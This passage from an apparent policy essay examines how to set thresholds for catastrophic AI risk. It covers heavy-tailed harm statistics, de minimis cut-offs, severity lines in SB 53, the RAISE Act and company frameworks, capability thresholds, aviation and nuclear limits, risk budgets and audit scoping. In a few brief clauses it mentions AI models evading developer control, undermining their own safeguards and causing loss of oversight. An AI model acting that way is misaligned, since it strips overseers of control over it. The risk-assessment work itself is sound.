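The standard mathematical model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution. If *m* is the size of the smallest event, the chance that an event is larger than *x* is (*m*/*x*)^*a*. The exponent *a* determines how quickly large events become rare, and a lower exponent means a heavier tail. At *a* = 1.2, an event larger than 10*x* is about 16 times less likely than an event larger than *x*.

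When *a* is greater than 1, the largest fraction *q* of events accounts for *q*^((*a*−1)/*a*) of the total harm. The smallest event in that fraction has size *m* × *q*^(−1/*a*), and events above any cut-off are on average *a*/(*a*−1) times as large as the cut-off. The average over all events is *a*/(*a*−1) times *m*, so events in the top fraction are on average *q*^(−1/*a*) times as large as events overall. Multiplying this ratio by *q* gives their share of the harm. The largest 1% of events account for about 5% of the harm at *a* = 3, 46% at *a* = 1.2, and 80% at *a* = 1.05.

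Past averages are therefore misleading. Suppose an examiner has a record of 50 events and the true exponent is 1.2. The chance that the record contains none of the largest 1% of events, which do nearly half the harm, is 0.99^50, or about 61%. If it contains none, the record's average will typically be little more than half the true average. With an exponent of 1.05, it will typically be about a fifth. If the record does contain a very large event, the average may instead be far too high.

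The rules differ in how much they depend on the exponent. Lowering it from 1.2 to 1.05 raises the 99th-percentile event size by a factor of 1.7, the average size by 3.5, and the average of the largest 1% by about 6. Expected shortfall was the best of these measures at detecting risk B, but it is also the most sensitive to the exponent, whose value is unknown.

The usual estimate of the exponent *a* from *n* events has a standard error of about *a*/√*n*, so distinguishing 1.2 from 1.05 with reasonable confidence requires roughly 250 disasters. Those events would all have to come from the same distribution, but AI systems and their safeguards change every few months. The 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected don't solve the problem, because they have no common unit of harm and come from databases that rely on press coverage. Ziosi and colleagues note that historical data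 are sparse or absent for unlikely, severe AI risks, and that loss of control has no relevant history at all. No one has established that AI harms follow a Pareto distribution, either.

If the size of events follows a power law with a tail exponent of 1 or below, the average size is infinite and expected loss is useless to the examiner. Actual harm has a ceiling, because a disaster can't kill more people than are alive, so the true average is finite. But that average may depend almost entirely on the probability of events near the ceiling.

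Examiners can ask experts for estimates instead, though Ziosi and colleagues say that the limits of this method for frontier AI have not been studied enough. They also mention robust decision making, a method from climate and disaster planning that tests each option against many plausible futures. An examiner could calculate the expected loss at several exponents and favour safeguards that are worth their cost at most of them. This seems more honest than choosing one exponent, but the method is largely untested on frontier AI.

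### Ignoring very small probabilities

Examiners cannot investigate every conceivable disaster, so they may want to drop those below some probability. Risk analysts call a risk *de minimis* if it is small enough to ignore. An auditor's "clearly trivial" level is similar, but it applies to errors already found, so it excludes them because the amounts are small, not because they are unlikely.

Besides saving time, a cut-off resolves an old puzzle about expected value. In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, winning $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds $1 to the expected winnings, so they are infinite, yet few people would pay even $100 to play. If players ignore outcomes less likely than one in a million, only the first 19 tosses count and the expected winnings are $19.

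The cut-off is hard to place, however. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, build on earlier work by the philosopher Martin Peterson, who rejected three ways of setting it:

- A fixed number is arbitrary. Nobody can explain why a lifetime risk of 1 in a million is negligible and one very slightly larger is not.
- One could ignore an artificial risk that is no greater than the natural risk of the same type. But natural risks can be serious, as with the radioactive gas radon, and some artificial risks have no natural counterpart. Loss of control over AI is presumably one of them.
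- One could ignore a risk if nobody could later establish whether it had caused harm. Suppose three substances each raise the chance of death by half a percentage point, from about 0%, from 1% and from 10%. Investigators could identify the first substance's victims, but they couldn't distinguish the third's from random variation. The added risk is the same in all three cases.

The last proposal would be especially bad for AI, because it would excuse any system that slightly worsened a problem that was already common.

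Peterson preferred a vague limit, below which some risks are clearly negligible. Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that any limit must depend on how many people bear the risk, and that this leads to a dilemma. If the example assistant gave each of its 100 million users a 1 in 10 million chance of dying each year, each user might reasonably ignore the risk, but about ten people would die every year. If examiners apply the limit to small groups, they can dismiss deaths that are almost certain to happen. If they apply it to everyone over all time, they must predict how the risk will combine with every other risk, which nobody can do.

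Whether a cut-off excludes a risk also depends on how people describe the risk. *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* (2023) repeats an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A house has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing asbestos, made up of a 1 in 20,000 chance for each of two types. With a cut-off of 1 in 15,000, the owner may ignore each type but not asbestos in general. An AI examiner could exclude risk B in the same way. If its 1 in 1,000 chance were split equally among ten possible pathogens, each would have a 1 in 10,000 chance, and a cut-off of 1 in 5,000 would exclude them all.

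Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, avoids this by replacing probability with abnormality. An outcome is abnormal to the extent that it would need a special explanation, as when a bus takes much longer than usual. Asbestos of one type or the other is exactly as abnormal as the less abnormal type, so splitting the risk by type changes nothing. But Lundgren and Stefánsson object that the most severe outcomes are sometimes the most abnormal. Extreme levels of radon are more dangerous and more abnormal than ordinary ones, so this cut-off could exclude the worst cases first. An unprecedented AI disaster would surely need a special explanation, which makes Smith's proposal a poor fit for rare but severe harms.

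Their remaining objection applies to any rule that ignores small risks. Suppose two paints for a playground are identical, except that one has a tiny chance of giving cancer to a child with a very rare condition. The rule treats the paints as equally good, but the safer one is obviously better. Similarly, a developer that could remove a one-in-a-billion risk without giving anything up should do so.

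Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022), in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, report that Aven and Seif have defended the cut-off as a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice". Aven and Seif have a point, since an examiner with limited time will leave something out with or without a rule. The playground paint example shows that small risks still count when someone is choosing a safeguard, but not that an examiner should spend a month looking for them.

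### Tiny chances of vast harm

Having no cut-off creates the opposite danger, which philosophers call fanaticism. A tiny chance of an enormous harm can outweigh everything else, so anyone can win an argument by imagining a larger harm.

How serious this is depends on whether severity has a limit. Suppose someone claims that the example assistant has a one-in-a-trillion chance each year of killing all 8 billion people alive. The expected loss is 0.008 deaths a year, which is negligible next to risk A's if each unit of risk A's loss is a death. If the examiner also counts 10 quadrillion people who might otherwise live in the future, the expected loss is about 10,000 deaths a year, ten times risk A's. Lundgren and Stefánsson set aside puzzles like the St. Petersburg game partly because infinite sequences have little practical relevance. That is reasonable, but a large enough finite number can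 cause the same trouble.

No evidence could distinguish a one-in-a-trillion chance from a one-in-a-quadrillion chance, so a threshold that low would only test which number someone had chosen to write down. It would be more useful to ask for a plausible account of how the harm would happen. For an epidemic, this would include who would use the assistant, which steps it would make easier, and what currently stops those people. Ziosi and colleagues describe early attempts to model AI risks by breaking a scenario into steps and estimating each one. It is reasonable to defer a claim that nobody can break down this way, however large the imagined harm.

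The AI disasters that experts worry about most are far outside this range. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave most of the risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within about five years. Even if an examiner divided those estimates by a thousand, the chance would still be at least 1 in 10,000.

An examiner who wants a cut-off should add up the chances of all the ways of reaching the same outcome, across all users and the whole period, before comparing the total with the cut-off. That would stop a developer from staying under the cut-off by assessing ten pathogens separately, but an examiner usually sees only one developer. If the cut-off were 1 in 10,000 a year and fifty developers each had an independent 1 in 11,000 annual chance of causing an epidemic, each could pass its audit, though the chance of at least one epidemic would be about 1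 in 220 a year.

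## Setting the severity line and the tolerable frequency

A limit such as 1 in 10,000 a year is meaningful only once someone decides which events it covers. An examiner therefore needs both a severity line, which sets how bad an event must be to count, and a tolerable frequency, which is the highest yearly chance of such an event that people will accept. Lawmakers and AI companies have been fairly willing to describe the severity, but almost none of them have published a frequency.

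### The severity lines in force

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

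At the end of 2025, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gave New York's line as 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage. The governor signed the final amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The definition in New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, now matches California's almost word for word. The findings at the start of SB 53 give no reason for choosing 50, which seems to be a convention, like the auditor's 5%.

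The European Union's AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes from the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of a model's reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The EU does not set a minimum number of deaths. Developers can sign the code of practice to show that they comply with the Act, and the code leaves each developer to define the level of risk it will accept.

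OpenAI uses two severity lines. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which contains its internal rules, covers "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. An AI-assisted attack that killed 300 people would therefore be above the legal line but below the internal one. When OpenAI published the second framework in May 2026, it said that the first remained the foundation of its own approach (OpenAI, 2026).

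Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines "catastrophic risk" in words rather than numbers. It gives the term its "plain meaning", with existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples, and the company deals with SB 53's definition in a separate document. The policy comes closest to a figure when it notes that, for new biological and chemical weapons, it is concerned with events at least as bad as COVID-19. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) also describes severe harm in words.

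| Document | Severity line | Condition on how the harm occurs | Tolerated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Single incident, three kinds of conduct | No figure; the risk must be "foreseeable and material" |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | The same | The same | The same |
| EU code of practice | Significant impact, with no number | Harm can spread at scale | Left to each developer |
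| OpenAI, legal duties | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Single incident, for the numbers | No figure |
| OpenAI, internal rules | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | "Instantaneous or irremediable" | No figure |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | The most severe potential harms | None general | No figure |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Severe harm | None general | No figure |

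### Harm that the wording leaves out

The words "single incident" exclude most cumulative harm. The example assistant encourages self-harm in 52,000 conversations a year. If one in a thousand of these leads to a death, that makes 52 deaths a year, more than California's threshold of 50. But under SB 53, even 5,000 such deaths a year wouldn't amount to a catastrophic risk, because each would be a separate incident and encouraging self-harm isn't one of the three kinds of conduct the law covers.

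Other cases are unclear because the law doesn't define "incident". If the assistant, without human oversight, defrauded 60 million people of $20 each, the total loss would be $1.2 billion. A court could count that as one incident or as 60 million separate ones.

Some sudden disasters fall outside the definition too. Suppose a criminal directs the assistant, step by step, through a cyberattack on hospitals that kills 60 people. The attack doesn't count under the second kind of conduct because a human oversaw it, though it would have counted if the assistant had acted alone.

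OpenAI's internal rules have a different filter. The company tracks a capability most closely only if the risk passes five tests:

- Plausible: someone can describe how the capability would lead to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can test models for the capability.
- Severe: the harm would reach the line of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Net new: nobody could have caused the harm in the same way, or as cheaply, with the tools of about 2021.
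- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm immediately, or no feasible measure could prevent or repair it.

A slow harm, however large, can pass the last test only if people could not correct it even in principle. OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement partly because the resulting loss of oversight might be irremediable. The "measurable" test also keeps a danger off the main list if nobody has a good way to measure it. OpenAI puts some of these dangers, such as a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards, on a second list for further research.

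Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the company had stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. The document on OpenAI's legal duties, however, lists manipulation as one of four categories of systemic risk. In it, OpenAI argues that monitoring a model after release is often a better way to deal with influence campaigns than testing it beforehand.

The companies keep the scope narrow mainly for focus. OpenAI set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and its other safety measures cover many lesser harms. Anthropic addresses other concerns through its usage policy and its research on social effects.

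This is a reasonable way to organise a company's work. A harm that builds up slowly also gives people time to respond, which an epidemic may not. But they will respond only if someone is counting the deaths, and if the assistant's 52 victims died in 52 different cities, people might not connect them. An examiner who treated one of these frameworks as a complete list of what matters would therefore miss these deaths. One simple fix would be to add a second severity line for the total deaths that the same fault causes in a year, across all incidents.

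### Capability thresholds instead of probabilities

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk addresses likelihood only with the phrase "foreseeable and material". A developer that put the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic at 1 in 10,000 a year couldn't tell from this whether the risk qualified. The law does require large developers to define thresholds for judging whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". These are capability thresholds, levels of model ability that trigger safeguards and are used in place of a measured risk. Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

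To set a capability threshold, a developer starts with a scenario, such as an amateur making a known pathogen, and works out what a model would have to do to make that scenario significantly more likely. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it can give someone with only a basic technical background meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. The developer then tests the model and, if it reaches the threshold, must install safeguards before release. OpenAI also requires safeguards during development at the "Critical" level, where the model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat.

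OpenAI's model Astra is a recent example. In August 2026, the company had preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how this evidence and a separate security incident led it to slow its work and pause some training for two weeks. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step.

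The main practical advantage of a capability threshold is that OpenAI could act on this finding without waiting for an attack or estimating the chance of one. But OpenAI can't tell from the finding alone how likely Astra is to cause severe harm, because that also depends on who can use it, how well its safeguards work and how well potential victims defend themselves. A model that 100 vetted researchers can use poses less risk than the same model with 100 million users.

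The frameworks give no probabilities, probably mainly because no test of a model can show how many terrorists will try to misuse it next year. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and asks for strong arguments instead. Its policy contains some precise numbers, but they measure ability. For example, one of its tests for automated AI research is whether AI has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress.

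OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It also adds a margin for doubt, and has treated models as past a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. But its published criteria for accepting a risk contain only tiers of ability and the phrase "acceptable levels", and no figure. Publicity may also be a reason for this, since a company that published the chance it would accept of killing thousands of people would see that number in headlines.

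### For and against an explicit risk threshold

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung made an early case for stating tolerable risk as a number. A risk threshold limits risk directly, for example by capping how many percentage points a model may add to the likelihood of a given amount of damage from cybercrime. They considered risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

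A calculation with invented numbers shows how the first step would guide the second. Suppose a developer will accept a 7.5 in a million chance each year that the example assistant helps someone cause an epidemic. Twenty groups a year try to use it this way, and any group that gets past the safeguards has a 1 in 100 chance of succeeding. The safeguards can then fail against at most about 1 group in 27,000, because 20 × 1/27,000 × 1/100 is about 7.5 in a million. If a less capable model gave each group that got past the safeguards only a 1 in 10,000 chance, its safeguards could fail against about 1 group in 270. Without the risk threshold, the developer could call either set of safeguards "robust" and nobody could show that the claim was wrong.

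Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) also argue in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a company with no stated tolerance still has one, implied by its choice of safeguards, but that outsiders can't easily examine it. They add that a stated figure makes it obvious when a company relaxes its standards.

Explicit thresholds would also make disagreements clearer. Suppose a developer thinks its model is safe enough and a critic doesn't. If both accept a limit of 1 in 10,000, they must disagree about how risky the model is. If neither states a limit, the developer may be willing to take more risk than the critic, in which case more testing won't settle the argument.

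The main objection is that the estimates are too poor to use. If 200 groups tried to misuse the assistant instead of 20, the safeguards in the example would have to be ten times better. The developer has little basis for choosing either number and would have an incentive to choose 20. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. They add that some harms, such as discrimination, are hard to express as a risk estimate, though capability thresholds work badly for those harms too.

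This objection is stronger against using risk estimates to approve a release than against publishing a limit. Even poor estimates can be informative when they are far from the limit. If every plausible assumption puts the risk at a hundred times the limit or more, the developer doesn't need a precise figure to know it should wait. The compromise that Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed therefore seems right, but companies have mostly adopted only its capability thresholds.

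Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, often because its framework used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The criteria come from industries like aviation and nuclear power, where explicit tolerances are normal, so low scores were predictable. The researchers also scored only the written frameworks, not the companies' practices. Even so, a reader can't check whether a risk is "acceptable" if the company never defines the word.

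The frameworks have changed since then, but the gap remains. In 2026, Ziosi and colleagues still listed tying acceptance criteria to actual harms as an unsolved problem. They also found that developers often leave out the safety margin that the EU code requires. This margin should allow for tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities, improvements after testing, and people who get around the safeguards.

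### Limits in older industries

US aviation regulators publish a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour on the chance of a failure that would prevent an airliner from continuing to fly and land safely. European certification guidance, AMC 25.1309, gives the reasoning behind the same figure. Serious accidents had been happening about once in a million flight-hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse, so they allowed one accident in ten million hours for all system failures together. They then made the admittedly arbitrary assumption that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share of one in a billion.

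An AI examiner could copy this method but not the number, because the example assistant holds 52 billion conversations a year, and one disaster per billion conversations would mean 52 disasters a year. AI developers also lack the long accident record that the aviation regulators started from.

The UK's nuclear industry has two limits for the risk of death, according to Ziosi and colleagues. A risk above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Operators must reduce any risk between the two until further reductions are no longer reasonably practicable. A middle band would suit AI because risk estimates are often uncertain by a factor of ten or more. A developer in that band would have to keep improving its safeguards instead of arguing about which side of a single limit it was on.

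British regulators have a separate target for nuclear accidents that kill 100 people or more. The upper limit on the chance of such an accident is 1 in 100,000 a year. The death count includes eventual deaths as well as immediate ones, which matters because radiation can cause fatal cancers decades later.

Larger accidents usually get stricter limits. Risk analysts plot the risk as a frequency–severity curve, or F–N curve, which gives the yearly frequency *F*(*N*) of events that kill at least *N* people. Both axes are usually logarithmic. Regulators draw a limit line on the same chart, often of the form *F*(*N*) = *k*/*N*^*b*, and the risk is too high wherever the curve rises above the line.

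The UK's Health and Safety Executive provides one point for such a line in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), which proposes treating an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. A line through that point with *b* = 1 has *k* = 0.01. It would allow an accident that kills at least 500 people once in 50,000 years, and one that kills at least a million once in 100 million years. Risk B, a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a million deaths, would be 100,000 times the limit.

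The exponent *b* is a moral choice. If a risk runs exactly along a line with *b* = 1, events with 100 to 1,000 deaths cause the same average number of deaths a year as events with 1,000 to 10,000. An exponent of 2, which the Netherlands has used for hazardous industrial sites, cuts the allowed deaths per year tenfold with each tenfold increase in event size. People have reason to prefer the steeper line if they think a society might never recover from a very large disaster, but not if they care only about expected deaths. As death tolls rise, though, the frequencies allowed by the steeper line soon become too low for anyone to check. Extended to a million deaths, the Dutch line would allow one such event in a quadrillion years.

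F–N curves also count events, so they can miss cumulative harm in the same way as SB 53. The Dutch line starts at ten deaths per event, so a chart with that starting point would omit the assistant's 52 separate deaths from self-harm. If the chart started at one death, it would show them as a frequency of 52 a year.

### A risk budget for the example assistant

Aviation's equal shares are an example of a risk budget, a total tolerated risk divided among the ways harm could arise. Suppose a regulator decides that the yearly chance of the example assistant contributing to an event with more than 50 deaths must not exceed 1 in 10,000, or 100 in a million. The figure is invented but not outlandish, since it is half the British limit for industrial accidents with at least 50 deaths.

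The examiner first holds back a quarter of the total, 25 in a million, for pathways nobody has listed, much as auditors use performance materiality to leave room for undetected errors. The examiner then splits the remaining 75 in a million equally among ten known pathways, such as help with a pathogen or an attack on a power grid, so each gets 7.5 in a million a year.

The size of the reserve is a guess, because nobody can estimate the risk of a pathway that nobody has thought of. A rough check would be to count what share of past AI incidents fell outside the lists of pathways in use at the time. If half of them did, a reserve of a quarter would look too small.

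The shares don't have to be equal either. If making the pathogen pathway safer is very expensive, the examiner could give it 30 in a million and the other nine pathways 5 in a million each, which still totals 75. Only the total matters, so one pathway can exceed its original share if others use less than theirs. Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable, and this partly answers that question.

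Adding the ten probabilities is safe even if the pathways are linked. For two pathways, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

The simple sum counts years with both disasters twice, so it can overstate the chance of at least one disaster but never understate it. The same holds for any number of pathways. The total chance would be exactly 75 in a million if the ten disasters could never happen in the same year, and very slightly less if they were independent. If they always happened together, it would be only 7.5 in a million, though the harm in that year would be much greater.

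This guarantee applies to the true probabilities, but an examiner has only estimates. Suppose one filter protects all ten pathways and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing badly in any year. If it fails, each pathway has a 1 in 100 chance of leading to disaster. This adds 10 in a million to each pathway's yearly probability of disaster, which is more than its whole share. An examiner who assumed that the filter worked when assessing each pathway would leave this risk out of every estimate, and so out of the total.

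Harms from linked pathways can also together exceed the severity line when each one alone falls below it. Two attacks that each kill 30 people are both below the line, but if the same fault causes both on the same day, 60 people die. The examiner should therefore consider the harm the shared fault could cause, as well as the harm each pathway could cause separately.

The budget also wrongly treats all events above 50 deaths alike. An annual chance of 7.5 in a million is within a pathway's share whether the event would kill 51 people or a million, yet the expected deaths are about 0.0004 a year in the first case and 7.5 in the second. An F–N line fixes this by adding stricter budgets for larger events. If the regulator keeps 1 in 10,000 for 50 deaths and uses *b* = 1, the whole budget for an event with 5,000 deaths, which OpenAI would class as severe harm, is 1 in a million.

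Leading developers may be unable to meet such a budget. The expert estimates in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* imply a chance of catastrophe of roughly 2% a year or more for most risks. If twenty developers shared equally in one such risk, each would account for about 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the entire budget. Not all of those catastrophes would involve deaths, and the experts may have been too pessimistic. But if they were even roughly right, every leading developer would exceed the budget, and the regulator would have to either stop them all or raise the limit.

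### Twenty developers and the group audit

If twenty developers each used the whole budget of 1 in 10,000 a year, their chances of contributing to a disaster would add up to 1 in 500 a year, or about 2% over ten years. To keep the whole industry at 1 in 10,000 a year, each developer would have to stay below 1 in 200,000, and each of its ten pathways would have to stay below 0.375 in a million.

Someone would then have to decide how to divide the industry's budget. Equal shares seem odd if one developer has 100 million users and another has 10,000. If the number of developers doubled, each existing one would also have to halve its risk, even if its models hadn't changed.

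Anthropic also stresses that the overall risk depends on many developers, but it concludes that it can't commit to unilaterally following its recommendations for the industry. If one careful company paused while others continued, it argues, the least careful developers would set the pace of development. A voluntary risk budget has the same problem because it binds only the developers who adopt it.

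Financial auditors face a version of this problem when they audit a group of companies. ISA 600, the international standard for group audits, requires the lead auditor to address aggregation risk, the probability that undetected and uncorrected errors across the group add up to more than overall materiality. The lead auditor therefore gives each component (part of the group) a working limit below the group's performance materiality. Auditors often call this limit component materiality, and the revised standard calls it component performance materiality.

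The component limits may add up to more than the group's limit. Suppose a group has a performance materiality of 375,000 and nine subsidiaries of equal size. Dividing it equally would give each subsidiary a limit of about 42,000. But some subsidiaries will overstate their profits and others will understate them, so the errors partly cancel. If the errors are independent and equally likely to go in either direction, their typical total grows with the square root of the number of subsidiaries, so for nine it is only three times the typical error in one. By that reasoning each subsidiary could have a limit of 125,000, although these limits add up to 1,125,000.

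The same reasoning would be a serious mistake for AI disasters, because one developer's chance of causing an epidemic doesn't cancel another's. If a regulator divided 100 in a million by the square root of twenty, each of twenty developers would get about 22 in a million, and their combined risk could reach almost 450 in a million, about four and a half times the intended total. Some AI models may reduce the danger from others, for instance by finding security flaws before attackers do, but a regulator should want good evidence of that before giving any developer a larger share.

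ISA 600 has another rule that would transfer better. The lead auditor sets a threshold, no higher than what would be clearly trivial for the whole group, and the auditors of each component must report any errors they find above it. The lead auditor therefore learns of errors that are too small to matter in one subsidiary but could matter in total. Similarly, developers could send their risk estimates to a single regulator even when the estimates are within their limits. Under SB 53, large developers already send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, usually every three months. The office could add up the risks if the summaries included probabilities, but the law doesn't require any.

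A group audit also has a lead auditor with the authority to set everyone's limits. In aviation, regulators rather than manufacturers set the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures. No one has that role for frontier AI, though a New York bill would partly create it. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* would give a state office until July 2028 to set minimum standards for developers' frameworks, to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The office would still have to decide what level is unreasonable.

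## Choosing which behaviours and uses to examine

An examiner with a severity line and a risk budget still has to decide which behaviours and uses to test. People use the example assistant for thousands of purposes, and a team with a few months may be able to test only several dozen of them properly.

### How auditors choose what to test

Financial auditors rank the balances in a company's accounts by size and inherent risk, which is how prone a balance is to error before considering the company's own checks. They spend the most time on balances that are both large and easy to get wrong. Money in the bank may be a large balance, but its inherent risk is usually low because the bank can confirm the figure. The amount set aside for future warranty claims may be smaller, but its inherent risk is higher because it depends on managers' guesses about how many products will break.

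Under ISA 315, the international standard on identifying risks, auditors combine the likelihood of an error with its possible size, so an unlikely error can still rank near the top if it would be very large. Under ISA 330, auditors must also do some testing on every material balance, including those they consider low-risk, because their ranking could be wrong. ISA 240, which covers fraud, requires them to make some of their tests unpredictable, because staff who know which balances auditors always skip know where to hide a theft. For example, auditors might test a few balances that they would normally consider too small to check.

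Someone examining an AI system can copy most of this but starts with a serious disadvantage. A company's ledger lists its accounts, but nobody has a complete list of what an AI system does.

### Four steps for an AI system

An examiner could adapt the auditor's method as follows:

1. List what people use the system for and the ways it might misbehave.
2. For each item, describe the worst credible harm, ignoring for now how likely it is.
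3. Keep every item whose worst harm crosses the severity line.
4. Rank the remaining items by exposure times harm.

Listing what to examine is hard, even within one company. Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, followed the drug company AstraZeneca for a year as it prepared for and went through an AI audit. Deciding what the audit should cover was one of the main difficulties. AstraZeneca had let each part of the business set up its own AI governance, though it also created a central board to review "high-risk" uses.

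Examiners can borrow from published lists of AI risks, but there are at least 74 of these, one with more than 1,700 entries, according to *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026). The paper's own list, written for the auditing company Eticas, has 70 entries and separates each risk from the ways it can arise. In its main example, the risk is that a 2023 version of GPT-4 will reveal an email address it was shown earlier. The model revealed the address in 0% of trials when the tester simply asked, 51% after the tester showed it one example of a model giving away an address, and 84% after three examples, so an examiner who tested only the simple request would have missed the risk.

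Galdon Clavell and colleagues also keep untested items on the list. They have no test yet for a model that leaks one customer's data to another, so they leave that entry blank. This is good practice because readers can distinguish "we tested this and found nothing" from "we didn't test this".

The second step leaves out likelihood so that a developer can't avoid a test by calling the event unlikely. The harm must still be credible. If the assistant misspells a drug's name, a patient could die, but it is hard to describe how that mistake would kill more than 50 people at once.

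In the third step, help with making a pathogen stays on the list because an epidemic could kill a million people. Encouraging self-harm, which could cause 52 deaths a year, stays only if the examiner has also set a threshold for total yearly deaths from the same fault. The examiner has to examine every item that stays on the list, but not necessarily for long. If a short test shows that the assistant can't help with even the easiest step of making a pathogen, the examiner can spend the remaining time on other items.

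The fourth step covers everything else. Suppose a person's name appears in one in ten conversations, and an employer asks the assistant to rank a job applicant in one in 10,000. These frequencies and the costs of the errors below are invented.

| What the assistant does | Occasions a year | Harm if it goes wrong | Exposure × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers a question | 52 billion | 1 minute correcting the mistake | 870 million hours |
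| Ranks a job applicant | 5.2 million | 100 hours of extra job hunting | 520 million hours |
| Spells a name | 5.2 billion | 10 seconds correcting the mistake | 14 million hours |

Ranking job applicants would come last if the uses were ordered by exposure alone, and first if they were ordered by harm alone. The table omits the assistant's failure rate because the examiner hasn't measured it yet. Auditors similarly rank balances by inherent risk before testing the company's internal controls.

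Hours are a poor unit for some of these harms because they don't capture what is wrong with, say, rejecting an applicant for being a woman. But the examiner only needs a rough ranking. If the estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, the top two items are effectively tied and both deserve a test, while misspelled names can probably wait.

### The EU's list of high-risk uses

Lawmakers have made their own lists of uses that need extra scrutiny. The EU AI Act's list, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Only certain uses within each area count as high-risk. For example, judging whether a person is creditworthy is on the list, but detecting financial fraud is not. Developers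 may sell high-risk systems if the systems meet requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. AI can also count as high-risk because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one.

A system on the list can still escape the high-risk label if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 6*, it must meet at least one of four conditions:

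- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

None of these exceptions applies if the system profiles people, which always makes it high-risk. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work.

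The developer decides whether its own system qualifies for the exemption. It must write down its reasoning before selling the system, register the system in an EU database and show the reasoning to the authorities if they ask. This resembles letting a company choose which of its accounts the auditor may skip, though the authorities can at least use the register to find out which systems to ask about.

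The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make the exemption harder to abuse. A developer couldn't avoid the high-risk label by adding a human reviewer, because the reviewer doesn't change what the system is for. A developer also couldn't avoid it by splitting a system into harmless-looking modules, because the authorities would judge modules that work together toward a high-risk purpose as one system.

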